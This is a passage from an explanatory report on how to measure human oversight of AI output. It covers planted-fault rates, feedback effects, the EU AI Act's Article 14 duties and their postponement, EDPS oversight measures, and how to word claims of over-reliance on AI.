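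Reviewers may also have good reason to check more when they expect more faults. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed financial summaries written by an AI. It was told that checking every line would take 27 minutes in total and that a missed error would waste 10 hours, so full checking saved time on average only if the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. The model did check more as the stated error rate rose, though not exactly as the theory predicted. People may respond differently, but the calculation applies to them too. With those figures, skipping a full check saves time on average at an error rate of 2% and wastes it at 10%, so a study that seeded errors at 10% would measure how people behave on a different problem from the one they face at 2%.

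Feedback on planted faults may also make participants more vigilant. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects before this and 51% after. Practice may explain part of the rise, but one participant said the results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Any added vigilance may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

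Researchers can test for these effects by randomly assigning reviewers to different fault rates, such as 2%, 5% and 10%, and withholding feedback until the end. If detection and false rejection both stay about the same, the cheaper high-fault design is probably safe. If both rise with the fault rate, the researchers should report the results at the rate closest to real work. An organisation that intends to plant faults permanently has less to worry about, because its reviewers will normally work under those conditions, but it has to remove every planted fault before the work reaches users.

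### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must also enable overseers to stay aware of what the article calls automation bias, meaning that people may follow a system automatically or too readily. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

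These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws from 2 August 2028.

Article 14 specifies neither a measure of over-reliance nor an acceptable level of it. It mentions over-reliance but not the opposite error, needless rejection. Awareness is also a weak standard, because the reviewer in the example could define automation bias perfectly and still let 14 faults through. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds the duty to enable awareness hard to enforce and argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

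The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 do not fill this gap. They concern which systems count as high-risk, as Malta's data protection authority explains in *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works.

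One official document does name measures. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a self-assessment list for them, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It suggests tracking the error detection rate and how often people override the system. It also recommends regularly planting anomalies, recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, and periodically testing operators' decisions without the system. The EDPS gives no target values and states that the checklist is not a formal compliance tool.

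The frequency of overrides is the easiest of these measures to collect and the least useful alone. In the example it is 1.6%, and it would be the same whether the person rejected 16 faulty changes or 16 sound ones.

### Choosing the measures

A study should record the decision that the overseer will actually make. If reviewers at work can approve a change, reject it or ask for a correction, participants should be able to do the same, with similar time, tools and skills. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments in their review used novices. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so results from novices could be a poor guide to how professional reviewers perform. The disadvantage of realism is that professionals' time is expensive and few of them may be available.

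When an AI gives a verdict on a case that overseers can also judge alone, such as a loan application, recording their first judgment helps researchers tell whether they adopted a mistake from the AI or had already made it themselves. But asking for a first judgment can change the result, as Himmelstein and Budescu found with numerical estimates. It can also reduce over-reliance by making people think before they see the AI's answer. For reviews of AI-written code, a first judgment hardly makes sense, because participants would have to write the code themselves first. As a compromise for verdicts, researchers could ask a randomly chosen half of the participants for a first judgment and compare their final decisions with those of the other half. Testing operators without the system, as the EDPS suggests, provides similar information and leaves the normal task unchanged.

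Studies of human oversight should report results for right and wrong output separately, with the number of items behind each percentage and the fault rate that reviewers faced. In an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals, some received hiring or lending recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others received them from an AI without that design. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, which a single rate of following recommendations would not have shown.

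Researchers also need to name the standard of comparison. The reviewer in the example misses 14 faults that a perfect reviewer would catch, but catches six that would get through if every change were approved unread, while rejecting 10 sound changes. If each review takes five minutes and each needless rejection wastes an hour, the reviewer spends about 83 hours on reviews and wastes another 10, or about 16 hours for every fault they catch. The review is worthwhile if a fault that reaches users does more harm than losing 16 hours of work. A typing mistake in a menu probably would not, but a security hole easily could.

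A second measure can show whether the conclusion depends on the method. To test whether the result reverses, researchers could show reviewers the same changes under two labels, "written by an AI" and "written by a colleague", and record both their trust ratings and the share of faults they catch. If reviewers rated the AI lower but let more faults through under its label, the two measures would suggest opposite conclusions about whether they trust the AI less than a colleague. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 30% from one of 45%, a study needs about 160 faulty changes under each label, or 16,000 changes in total if 2% are faulty. Researchers would also have to mislead participants about who wrote some of the code.

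The second measure also matters when comparing interfaces. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Buçinca and colleagues that interfaces designed to make people think harder reduce over-reliance but receive worse ratings than less demanding ones. A designer who relied on ratings would therefore remove the feature that reduces over-reliance.

Some organisations will be unable to afford any of these studies and will want to use their existing logs. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built attention checks into a tool that suggests code to students. Higher acceptance rates were associated with worse results on the checks, and more time spent on suggestions was associated with better results. Logs could therefore help identify reviews that deserve a second look. They cannot replace a detection rate, because a careful reviewer whose AI is usually right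 would also tend to have a high acceptance rate.

### Wording a claim of over-trust

Participants in both experiments approved a lot of faulty work, but this doesn't show that programmers over-trust AI, because faults in code are hard to find whoever wrote it. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that their participants may have been inclined to accept AI suggestions, or that disproving a statement may take more mental effort than confirming it. Neither experiment can separate these explanations, because neither compared AI-written work with the same work labelled as human-written.

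A better summary of the first experiment would be "Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 planted defects that the supplied checks did not reveal, and in 34 of those cases they were highly confident in the code." For the reviewer in the example, it would be "When 2% of changes were faulty, the reviewer approved 14 of 20 faulty changes and rejected 10 of 980 sound ones." The 14 approvals support a claim of over-reliance on faulty output, and the 10 rejections let readers judge whether too many sound changes were rejected for the six faults caught.

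To call this over-trust, researchers would also need evidence that trust was the reason. For example, they could give randomly chosen reviewers accurate information that lowers their trust in the AI, then see whether those reviewers catch more faults without rejecting many more sound changes. If their trust falls but they catch no more faults, they probably need better tests, more time or more training, and a warning not to trust the AI would do little to help.
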